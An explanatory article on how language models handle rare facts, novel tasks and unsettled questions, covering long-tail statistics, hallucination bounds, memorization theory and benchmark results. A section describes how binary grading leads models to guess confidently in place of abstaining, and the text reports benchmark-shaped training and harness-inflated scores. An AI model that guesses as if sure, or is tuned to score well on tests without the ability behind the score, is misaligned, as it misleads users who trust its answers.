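# Language models on rare cases and on questions without settled answers

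## What counts as rare, new or unsettled

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People now ask them about rare diseases, the rules of minor courts, unsolved mathematical problems and unsettled moral disputes. The writing the models learned from contains little useful information on such matters, or contains conflicting answers. AI researchers disagree about how far anyone can rely on a model in these cases, partly because they use "rare" and "new" to mean different things.

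### How a model learns

Training usually runs in stages. In pre-training, the developer assembles a corpus of web pages, books and computer code and has the model predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) at every position. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. This reduces the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01.

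Training lowers the average loss over the corpus, so common material dominates. Three Google researchers, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, note in their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) that the expected adjustment from a fact is proportional to its share of the corpus. A fact that appears in one document adjusts the weights once, and later adjustments for more common material can undo that change. A generic guess is often an easier way to lower the loss than learning the specific fact. Their example is a person born in eighteenth-century France, for whom "peasant" is a better guess than any particular individual.

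The developer then fine-tunes the model by continuing to train it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and a grader scores the attempts. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the simple version to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model may take thousands of steps before it proposes a solution, and the score for that solution is then used as the training signal for every step. The method requires a way to score solutions, which is a problem for questions nobody knows how to grade.

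In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, but the text of the prompt still shapes the answer. A user can paste in a lease and ask about the notice period, or give three words of an invented language with their translations and ask for the plural of one of them. The lease and the invented words appear nowhere in the training corpus, but the model learned in training how to read and to continue a pattern. Search engines and similar tools extend this mechanism by fetching text and adding it to the prompt.

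### Distance from the training data

The training distribution is the mix of texts and tasks from which a model's training examples come, with their relative frequencies. A distribution shift is any difference between that mix and the cases the model is given in testing or use. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each input does not. For example, in ReDial, a test that Badhe and colleagues cite, models often failed at reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English that they solved reliably in standardized English. In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. For example, the correct answer to "Who is the British monarch?" changed from Elizabeth II to Charles III on 8 September 2022.

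The long tail consists of the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of all cases. The frequency of facts in web text roughly follows a power law, with a few facts appearing constantly and most hardly ever. Suppose there are a million facts, and the fact at rank r occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/r. The 100 most common facts then account for about 36% of all occurrences. Each of the 990,000 facts below rank 10,000 accounts for less than one occurrence in 140,000, but together they make up almost a third of the total. A model can therefore do well on common questions while its users still often ask about rare facts.

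An out-of-distribution case is one that the training distribution would produce very rarely or never. These cases are hard to identify because outsiders can seldom inspect a leading model's corpus, and even for those who can, the link between text and behaviour is unclear. Sutskever told Patel that pre-training is "very difficult to reason about" because, when a model errs, one cannot easily tell whether the data happened to give that point too little support.

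Addition illustrates the remaining terms. Take a model trained on sums of numbers with up to five digits. It interpolates when it answers a new sum of two four-digit numbers, and it extrapolates when the numbers have twelve digits. If it learned Roman numerals separately and now adds in Roman numerals, it is composing, which means combining things it learned separately to solve a new case. A model that had memorized individual sums might fail on the next unfamiliar pair, but for a model that had learned the rule for carrying, twelve-digit sums would differ little from four-digit ones. So how far a case lies from the training data depends partly on what the model learned from that data.

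### Five ways for a case to be rare

- A rare fact, such as a procedural rule of one lower court. Models that do well on bar examination questions frequently invent answers at this level, according to Badhe and colleagues.
- A rare task, such as correcting the transcription of an old handwritten manuscript. Models come close to human accuracy at it, but one study in the same survey found them inserting archaic letters from the wrong period.
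- A new combination of familiar parts, such as a message that changes language in mid-sentence. A model may handle both languages well and still slide into the dominant one.
- A new kind of task, such as a video game without instructions, whose rules and goal the player has to discover. The ARC-AGI-3 test consists of such games.
- A world that has changed since training. A programming library renames a function after the corpus ends, and code that was correct in every training example no longer runs.

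One case can be rare in several of these ways, but the remedies differ. If the model lacks the court rule or the library's new manual, the user can put that document in the prompt. Adding a document does little for the bilingual message, where no knowledge was missing, and no such document exists for the game. Even when the model seems to lack information, supplying it may not be enough. In the MIMIC-RD study, which Badhe and colleagues also review, open-source models failed to predict about 60% of the rare diseases observed even though the prompt listed the relevant signs.

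### Three kinds of unsettled question

A question is unsettled when the relevant experts have no agreed answer to it. Some questions are unsettled only because nobody has solved them yet, though there is already a way to prove a solution correct. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had solved two problems from a benchmark of 68 that were still open. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, verified both solutions.

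On other questions, experts disagree even though facts could decide between their positions. Most astronomers explain the motions of galaxies by unseen dark matter, while a minority would change the law of gravity instead. The two groups largely agree on which observations would count as evidence. A language model's training data contains arguments from both, but in very unequal amounts.

There are also questions on which experts disagree and share no test for who is right. For example, philosophers disagree about whether a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a small population of very happy people. They also disagree about what could settle the question. Some treat a strong intuition as evidence, while others treat it as a bias to explain away, so more ordinary data would not resolve the disagreement.

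Questions move between these classes. Until the 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Research then showed that a bacterium causes a large share of them. If a model were trained only on medical writing from 1975, nearly every explanation of ulcers in its data would be wrong. Training would not correct the error, because the loss measures only how well the model predicts what people wrote.

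Rare cases and unsettled questions belong together because the training text does not simply contain the answer to either, as it contains the capital of France many thousands of times. A model will still produce a fluent answer. For a rare case, the likeliest continuation often comes from more common cases that look similar. For an unsettled question, it often comes from whichever position takes up the most text or whichever one fine-tuning favoured. Studies that Badhe and colleagues review found models leaning towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy groups, especially after fine-tuning on human feedback. Errors are easier to measure on rare cases, because a specialist can usually look up a rare disease and check the model's answer, whereas questions in population ethics have no agreed answers to check against.

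### What models do beyond their data

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library and the ARC-AGI tests, has long argued that models cope badly with real novelty. In March 2026, in Fast Company's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said they depend on "memorization and retrieval". He grants that they hold more knowledge than any person but says they have "very low ability to recombine that knowledge at test time". This is harsher than the familiar complaint that models only recombine what they have seen.

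His argument rests on a distinction between skill and intelligence. In a comparison reported by The Decoder, skill is like travelling on an existing road network, and intelligence is like building roads to new places. With enough data, a developer can lay roads almost everywhere people usually go, so only unfamiliar tasks can show which of the two a system has. The ARC-AGI-3 games were meant to be such tasks. The best models scored below 1% when the games appeared, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

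Chollet has revised his estimates as results have come in. In a December 2024 statement reproduced by Willison (2024), he credited OpenAI's o3 with an ability to adapt to novel tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models". A year later he criticized large-scale pre-training specifically, writing in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) that this stage of training "has plateaued on true generalization". By then progress was coming from other methods. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the main one as a refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a program for a single task.

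Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, under the conditions that treat all developers alike. Pixel Magazine reported that Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI). His foundation, ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post from the foundation that Chollet reviewed, calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declines to call the model AGI, because the games are small, closed and deterministic.

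His March remark that models are "lost" in a game they have never played is no longer true of the best models. His narrower claim about open-ended situations in the real world still stands. He did not invent it afterwards, since he had said in the same March interview that even a near-perfect score would not amount to human level. This claim is harder to test, and ARC Prize is still exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation.

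Sutskever told Patel that models do generalize, but "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he says models are like the first, only more so. He suspects that companies, without quite intending to, let published tests influence their choice of reinforcement learning tasks, and that this helps explain why models score so well on tests but then make mistakes in use. His example is a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

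Sutskever accepts that evolution gives people an advantage over machines in vision and movement. He rejects this explanation for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone, and concludes that people may have a better learning algorithm than machines do. He also thinks machines could have a similar one.

The interview predates Astra by about ten months. ARC Prize found that when the test setup preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves, the model needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. So within a single game, a model can learn from less experience than a person does. But Sutskever's point was mostly about the enormous amount of data that models are trained on beforehand, which this result doesn't address.

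Developers tend to be more confident that present methods will keep working. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and says it has already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. This confidence has a basis beyond marketing. A larger corpus makes some rare facts less rare. Reinforcement learning on many graded problems can teach a model ways to work through a case, which may carry over to cases nobody has written about, and search and code execution supply what the weights lack. On this view, each generation of models will handle more of the rare cases. Some support comes from outside the company. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, praised Astra's "ability to navigate and solve novel environments" in a comment that OpenAI included in its announcement and that Live Science's *OpenAI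 claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes.

The same article reports that Astra did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one independent index of general ability, and did worse on customer support and on reasoning over long documents. Its headline score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 should also be read with caution, because it came from a setup built around OpenAI's own features. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* puts the fair comparison at 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large jump. A bigger model does not help equally with every kind of rare case. Badhe and colleagues report that the gains from scale have gone mostly to facts that were already common.

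As Patel put it to Sutskever, developers can either keep adding training environments or look for a method that makes learning in one environment improve performance in another. If they add coverage faster than users bring new cases, users may see few failures even from a model that generalizes poorly. But coverage alone will not catch up if the tail is as heavy as the arithmetic above suggests and new cases keep appearing. The evidence in this argument comes almost entirely from games, programs and proofs, where a model's success can be checked. Anyone defending one of these positions needs a further argument to extend it to questions for which experts have no shared test.

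## What learning theory says about cases seen once or never

Whether adding more text can cover the long tail of rare cases depends on how much of the tail a corpus has missed. Statisticians can estimate this without counting the missing cases, using a simple method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a corpus consists of N independent draws from a fixed distribution over statements, in which statement i has probability pᵢ. The missing mass is the total probability of all the statements that never came up. Statement i stays absent through N draws with probability (1 − pᵢ)^N, so the expected missing mass is the sum, over all statements, of

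pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^N.

Nobody knows the pᵢ, but anyone who has the corpus can count its singletons, the statements that occur exactly once. A singleton can sit in any of N places and must be absent from the other N − 1, so statement i is a singleton with probability N pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). Adding these probabilities up and dividing by N gives the expected singleton rate, which is the sum, over all statements, of

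pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1).

The two expressions differ only by one in the exponent, and their sums never differ by more than 1/N. So the missing mass is about the number of singletons divided by the sample size.

We can also see this without algebra. If we remove a random statement from the corpus, the rest contains no copy of it exactly when the statement was a singleton. The singleton rate is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen statement appears nowhere else in the corpus, and the chance that the next statement from the same source is new is about the same.

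If a corpus holds a million statements and 200,000 of them occur only once, about 20% of new draws will be statements that the corpus does not contain, though this estimate doesn't identify them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) restates a guarantee for the estimate. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is at most 1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N), where N is the number of draws. For a million draws and γ = 5%, that limit is about half a percentage point, however many different statements exist.

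Coverage improves slowly as the number of draws grows. If the fact at rank r in the earlier million-fact example has probability proportional to 1/r, the facts still unseen after a million draws account for about 15% of the total probability. That share is still about 11% after two million draws, and between 2% and 3% after ten million.

### From singletons to errors

Kalai and his co-authors, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, use the singleton rate to derive a lower bound on how often a base model hallucinates. A base model is one that has been through pre-training only, and a hallucination is a plausible but false statement. Their running example is birthdays. In May 2025 they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

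The proof starts with classifying statements as true or false, which is easier than writing answers. Half the statements are true, and the other half are false ones chosen at random. Any language model can be used as a classifier by accepting a statement as true if the model's probability for it exceeds a threshold. For birthdays the threshold is 1/364, because each person has 364 wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when it writes answers is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier.

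If a person's birthday is absent from the corpus, nothing in training can depend on that date, so we can treat it as drawn at random after training has finished. The sorter's expected error on this person is then one half, the same as a coin toss, whatever the model's probabilities are. Adding this up over all the absent people gives a sorting error of at least about half the missing mass. Doubling this bound gives the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

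The full statement holds with probability at least 99%:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures miscalibration, explained below. For a large corpus, the bound is approximately its usual summary, which is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model will get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The guarantee is weaker for a smaller corpus. With a million training examples, the third term alone subtracts about 12 percentage points, and the guaranteed error rate falls to 7.7% even if δ is zero. With a billion examples, the guaranteed error rate is about 19%.

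The theorem uses singletons only to estimate how many facts are absent from the corpus, and does not claim that models get the singletons themselves wrong. To show that the bound is nearly tight, Kalai and colleagues construct a learner that memorizes every birthday in the corpus, including those that appear only once, and guesses at random on the rest. It makes errors only on absent facts, at a rate close to the singleton rate. A real model may do worse, since later training can undo what it learned from a single document.

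The proof assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that each correct answer is picked independently at random from its set of possible answers, so no other fact gives a clue to it. It also assumes that training examples and later questions come from the same distribution, that the training text contains no errors, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect relaxing the last two assumptions to raise the error rate.

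The remaining condition concerns δ. Responses to which the model gives a probability above the threshold make up some share of its output and some share of the training text, and δ is the difference between the two shares. If they differ, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the pre-training loss, so training tends to close the gap. The bound therefore applies to a model that imitates its corpus well. Consistent with this, OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

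*Innovation* (2026) has since derived a similar floor from weaker conditions, but the error rate it guarantees is lower. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites some experimental support from simulations by Miao and Kearns, who varied how much of the training set was novel and found that hallucination changed as the theory predicts.

### Facts that follow a rule, and the option to abstain

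The sum 48,213 + 7,964 may not appear anywhere in a corpus, but its answer is not independent of the sums that do, so a proof can't treat it as drawn at random after training. Kalai and Vempala (2024) distinguished arbitrary facts, which a learner must observe, from systematic facts, which follow from rules. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the later paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues that Nature published in April 2026, gives grammar as an example of a regularity that does not force errors.

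A model can still get a systematic fact wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in 2025 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the right answer, 1. DeepSeek-V3 had the information it needed, but it handled the word as a few multi-letter tokens and had no good procedure for counting the letters inside them. Success on a rare case governed by a rule depends on whether the model has acquired the rule, which a count of singletons doesn't measure.

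A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. This does not contradict the theorem, because the program abstains in many places where the training text gives an answer, which makes its δ large. Kalai and colleagues therefore limit the common claim that hallucination is inevitable to base models. Fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain, which reduces the number of false birthdays it gives but does not add any correct ones.

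"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes much of the guessing that survives fine-tuning to grading. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an abstention, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper grade this way. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 95% sure would average half a point, so it should answer.

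### Why a good learner memorizes rare examples

The singletons are also training examples, so a developer has to decide what a learner should do with them. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that the traditional statistical advice to be wary of fitting isolated points, which may be noise, is wrong for long-tailed data.

Vitaly Feldman's "Does Learning Require Memorization?" models each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, divide by species, angle and background. A learner often can't classify a subpopulation reliably until it has been trained on one member. In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations will have contributed exactly one. Memorizing that example's label improves predictions on every later member if the subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/n, but gains nothing if the subpopulation is so rare that no other member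 will turn up. The learner can't tell from a single example which is true. In a long-tailed distribution, subpopulations with frequencies around 1/n add up to a substantial share of all cases, so a learner has to memorize both kinds of example to get close to the best possible accuracy.

Feldman defines an example's memorization score as the probability that a model labels the example correctly after training on data that includes it, minus the probability after training on the same data without it. An example counts as memorized if its score is above some fixed level, such as 0.5. If the model could have inferred the label from the rest of the data, the score is low, however well the model fits the example.

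He also puts a price on not memorizing. The error of any learner exceeds the minimum by at least τ₁ times the number of singletons it mislabels, where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind of item. In words, τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind of item that has appeared exactly once. Feldman's example has 50,000 kinds with frequencies proportional to 1/rank, and 50,000 training examples. There τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. Suppose there are ten equally common labels. A learner that ignores its singletons will guess a tenth of them correctly and mislabel the rest, which costs it about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

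The Good–Turing estimate implies that if 17% of the examples are singletons, then about 17% of new cases belong to kinds the learner has never met. Even the best learner, which memorizes, can only guess at those. In this example it errs on about 15% of all new cases, compared with about 22% for the learner that doesn't memorize.

The argument for memorizing rare examples extends to some wrong labels. If a mislabelled example belongs to a subpopulation with many other examples, the learner can infer the correct label from those, and memorizing the wrong one can do harm. If the example is the only one of its kind, the learner has no better evidence than the given label, so memorizing it is still the best choice as long as labels are usually right.

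Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on standard image datasets. When they retrained a network without the examples they estimated it had memorized, accuracy fell significantly. They also found pairs of an unusual training image and a similar test image, where removing the training image worsened the prediction for the test image and hardly affected any others. Privacy research supports the theory indirectly. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can influence a model, which keeps it from memorizing individual labels. In one comparison that Feldman cites, accuracy on photographs of house numbers was 82.7% with such training and 92.8% without it.

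*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first test of the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports supporting evidence from both images and language, but says it is unclear how far the settings of the proofs carry over to more typical datasets. Under the theory, a memorized example helps only with later cases of the same kind, so it does not help with a case that combines two rare things and resembles no stored example.

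### Combining features seen once

*Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2026) studies that situation in a model simple enough for proofs. Each case has about s active features out of d possible ones. The frequency of feature i is proportional to i^(−α), so most features are rare. Every feature has a weight, and the correct output is the sum of the active features' weights, each with a plus or minus sign. The learner has to recover the weights from n examples, far fewer than d.

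When there are more unknown weights than examples, many sets of weights fit the data equally well. The learner in the theorem uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent finds this solution if it starts from zero. When the data contain no noise, the solution fits every training example exactly. It gives zero weight to any feature that never occurred in the training examples.

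A small example shows how a learner can make a correct prediction for two rare features it has never seen together. Suppose many examples contain only the common features A and B, and together these examples fix A's weight at 2 and B's at 3. One example contains A, B and a rare feature R, and its output is 9, so R must have weight 4. Another contains A and a rare feature Q, and its output is 1, so Q has weight −1. For a new case that contains only R and Q, the learner correctly predicts 4 + (−1) = 3, although it has seen each feature only once.

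The method fails if two rare features have only occurred together. If their joint contribution is 6, the minimum-norm solution gives each 3, which will usually be wrong. The main step in Zhou and colleagues' proof is therefore to show that if frequencies fall steeply enough, most examples contain at most one rare feature, so the learner recovers almost every feature that occurs in the data. Without noise, and with α above 1, the error on new combinations of these features shrinks towards zero as n grows. For α = 2, ignoring logarithmic factors, the upper bound on this error halves when the amount of data quadruples. With noisy outputs, the proof requires α above 2, and each rare feature in a new case adds an error of about the variance of the noise.

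A thousand features form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples. A learner that stored combinations whole would need an example of every pair, while one that recovers the separate weights could manage with about a thousand well-chosen examples, once it knows the common features. This partly answers the complaint that models merely memorize and retrieve, since here memorized pieces make new answers possible.

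But the linear model composes automatically because the correct output is a sum, so Zhou and colleagues also trained neural networks. Each input was three images of handwritten digits, and the network had to add the digits. Low digits were common in the 32,000 training inputs and 9 was the rarest, appearing about 100 to 550 times depending on the run. Every test input contained at least one 9, drawn from images the network had not seen, and most of the combinations did not appear in training.

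Networks that processed each of the three images separately and then combined the results did well, with test losses of about 0.5 to 2.25. A network of the same basic type that took in the three images as layers of a single picture did far worse, with test losses of about 10 to 18.

In a further experiment with even rarer material, the researchers took ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, gave them the values 0 to 9, and placed one image of each in the training data exactly once. Each test input contained two of these images. The researchers also repeated the training with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that kept the networks from fully memorizing the data.

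| Network | Test loss when it memorized | Test loss with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Images separate, outputs added | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Images separate, linear combination | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Images separate, two-layer combination | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Images processed together | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Memorizing helped the networks that could compose but made almost no difference to the one that could not. All of them had fitted the training data almost perfectly, so a low training loss does not indicate whether a network will compose.

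The test reused the same ten character images as the training data, so only the combinations were new. The successful networks also received input that their designers had already divided into the right three parts. A language model that reads a contract or a case history has to find the parts itself. Zhou and colleagues describe their networks as small and simple, and add that memorization can harm composition when a rare feature has a wrong label or happens to coincide with something irrelevant.

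### Whether learners only interpolate

A common objection to results of this kind is that neural networks only interpolate, so they should fail on cases outside their data. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) tested this claim using a standard geometric definition. Each example is treated as a point, and the convex hull of the training set is the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. A new point counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and as extrapolation if it falls outside.

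With one measurement per example, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest, and most new points fall inside it. With more measurements, a point lies outside the hull whenever some weighted sum of its measurements is higher than the same sum for every training example. In a hundred dimensions, there are so many possible weighted sums that a new point almost always exceeds every training example on at least one of them. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi showing that it takes about 2^(d/2)/d examples before a new point is likely to fall inside the hull. For d = 100, that is around 11 trillion examples.

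Real images behaved the same way. The researchers took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and randomly chose some of the 512 dimensions of its internal representations. With 10 dimensions, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 dimensions, 26% did, and with 30, 1% did. Yet such networks classify new photographs well. The researchers conclude that image models almost always extrapolate, and that whether an image falls inside the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed.

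*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) replies that images look high-dimensional but often lie on a surface of much lower dimension, called a manifold. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this point by showing that even data on a one-dimensional curve fall outside the hull if the curve bends through many dimensions. A circle illustrates the disagreement, because any new point on it lies outside the convex hull of the other points and so counts as extrapolation by the geometric definition. Yet the new point also sits between two neighbours on the arc, and it would be natural to predict its properties from theirs.

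The claim that "models only interpolate" is false if it refers to the convex hull. It might be true of the manifold, but that version predicts nothing until someone specifies the manifold, which nobody has done for legal arguments or medical histories. The theorem of Zhou and colleagues shows that the hull matters little when the task has a known structure. If no training example contains both R and Q, no weighted average of training examples can contain both at full strength, so every case that combines them lies outside the hull. The learner still gets these cases right because its weights add up in the same way as they did in the training examples.

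### Whether real tasks have the structure the theorems assume

None of these proofs can show that its assumptions hold for real language. The Good–Turing estimate applies to new samples from the same source as the corpus, but the questions people ask aren't a random sample of the web. The missing share could be far above 20% for a specialist in rare diseases, who may ask mostly about conditions the web barely covers, and close to zero for a pupil doing standard homework.

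The estimate also depends on what one counts. Most long sentences in a corpus occur only once, so counting sentences would give a missing mass near 100%, yet models often write correct new sentences. Counting facts gives a lower figure but requires deciding when two sentences state the same fact. For example, a birthday that appears once as a date may also be implied by a report that the person turned forty on a certain day.

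Many facts are partly arbitrary and partly systematic. The symptoms of a rare disease depend partly on which organ it affects, so a model could infer some of them but would need to have read the others. The singleton bound covers only the part that nothing else predicts, and no theorem gives the size of that part for medicine or law. Researchers can get some indirect evidence of its size by comparing how often facts occur in a corpus with how accurate models are on them.

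Many combinations are harder to learn because their effects are not the sum of the effects of their parts. Two drugs may each be safe but dangerous together, and a learner that adds their separate effects will miss this. If any pair of a thousand drugs might interact in its own way, there are again 499,500 facts to learn. The noiseless proof also requires α above 1, but α equals 1 in the classic long tail, where frequency is proportional to 1/rank. When Zhou and colleagues simulated that case, errors rose both on ordinary test data and on new combinations. Experiments that plant rare tasks in the training data of real language models can show whether the models combine what they have learned despite these difficulties.

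All the theorems about error also require each question to have a correct answer or a set of acceptable ones. Kalai and colleagues start by dividing plausible responses into valid ones and errors. Responses to an unsolved mathematical problem can be divided this way, but there is no agreed division for a dispute in population ethics, so the error rate that the theorem bounds is undefined there.

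## How often a fact appears in training text and how well models know it

The singleton bound concerns only facts that a corpus lacks. To measure how well a model learns facts that the corpus contains, researchers count the documents that mention each fact, ask the model about it, and plot accuracy against the count. When they can't see the corpus, they use a proxy for the count, such as how many people read the subject's Wikipedia page.

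### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used an entity linker to count the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. An entity linker is a program that identifies which person, place or thing each name in a text refers to. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. Processing 2.1 terabytes of training text this way took a 128-core machine about three weeks.

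They then gave quiz questions to open models trained on these corpora. The largest, BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters (weights), answered 25% of questions correctly when its corpus had about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it had about 10,000. So BLOOM missed many facts that its corpus contained several times.

The document counts are rough. In a sample of 300 matching documents that the researchers read, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. The researchers also dropped every question with a count of zero, because a zero probably meant that the entity linker had made a mistake. Their curve therefore doesn't cover facts that are missing from the training text altogether.

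### Whether frequency is the cause

A curve of this kind shows only a correlation, and questions about obscure subjects might be harder for some other reason. To check this, Kandpal and colleagues compared the models with human annotators who could read the relevant Wikipedia text. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst.

For a more direct test, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web pages. They then sampled 100 questions from each frequency range, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the corpus), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but about the same on questions that had few, because the first model had already done poorly on them.

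This is good evidence that training on text about a fact causes a model to know it. It is weaker evidence about rare facts, because the first model knew little about them. Measuring how one more document affects a model's knowledge of a rare fact would require adding documents instead of deleting them. Deleting pages also removed other information about the same people and places, which may explain some of the lost knowledge.

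*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares six versions of the open model OLMo saved at different points in its training. How often a fact appeared in the training text strongly predicted recall across languages, and this link appeared early and grew stronger as training went on.

### Popular and obscure subjects

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, 14,000 questions generated from the public database Wikidata and covering 16 kinds of relationship, such as who directed a film. Mallen and colleagues measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. Page views reflect what people read more than what they write, and they change over time, but they are available even when a developer keeps its training corpus secret.

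Accuracy rose with the subject's popularity for almost every kind of question. The exceptions included questions about which country something belongs to, which a model can often answer by guessing from the name. A model can therefore score well on an obscure subject without having learned anything about it.

GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, compared with 25% for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, the scores were 19% and 16%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models mainly learn more about popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found size more helpful. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, however, matching human accuracy would take a model thousands or even millions of times larger than BLOOM. They give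 two figures for the size required, a quadrillion parameters and more than a quintillion.

A newer study may reconcile the two. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references, which an automated system verified. They found that recall follows

σ(a + b log N + c log f)

where N is the number of parameters, f is how much the training data contains on the topic, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Size and frequency can therefore partly substitute for each other. If PopQA's obscure subjects lay on the flat lower part of the curve for the models of 2022, a larger model would have gained little on them, though a much larger one could gain a lot. The two variables explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four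 families, and 74–94% within a single family. The rest presumably includes differences in how developers select data and train.

### Rare words

*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) studied words instead of facts, using models whose whole training text the researchers could count. One example has two correct sentences, one about a cat sleeping on a mat and the other about a boat sailing on the sea. Swapping "cat" and "boat" makes both sentences wrong. A model passes if it gives the correct sentences a higher probability, and guessing scores 50%. In the real test, both swapped words come from the same frequency range, such as words that occur once in the corpus. Because the correct and wrong pairs contain the same words, a model gains nothing by preferring common ones.

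A much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the sentences. To check that the test was fair, the researchers replaced each rare word with the invented word "blick", showed Llama one training sentence containing it, and asked which of two new sentences used it correctly. They kept only the sets that Llama solved. Two further tasks covered inflections, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", and grammatical agreement.

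The 16 models came from eight network designs, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million. Average accuracy was lower on the rarest words than on the most common, by 21 percentage points with the smaller corpus and 16 with the larger. On word meaning alone, it was lower by 32 and 29 points. The designs also differed more on rare words. With the larger corpus, the gap between the best and worst designs on word meaning was 3.8 times as wide for the rarest words as for the most common. A benchmark of common words would therefore hide much of the difference between designs, at least for models of about 125 million parameters.

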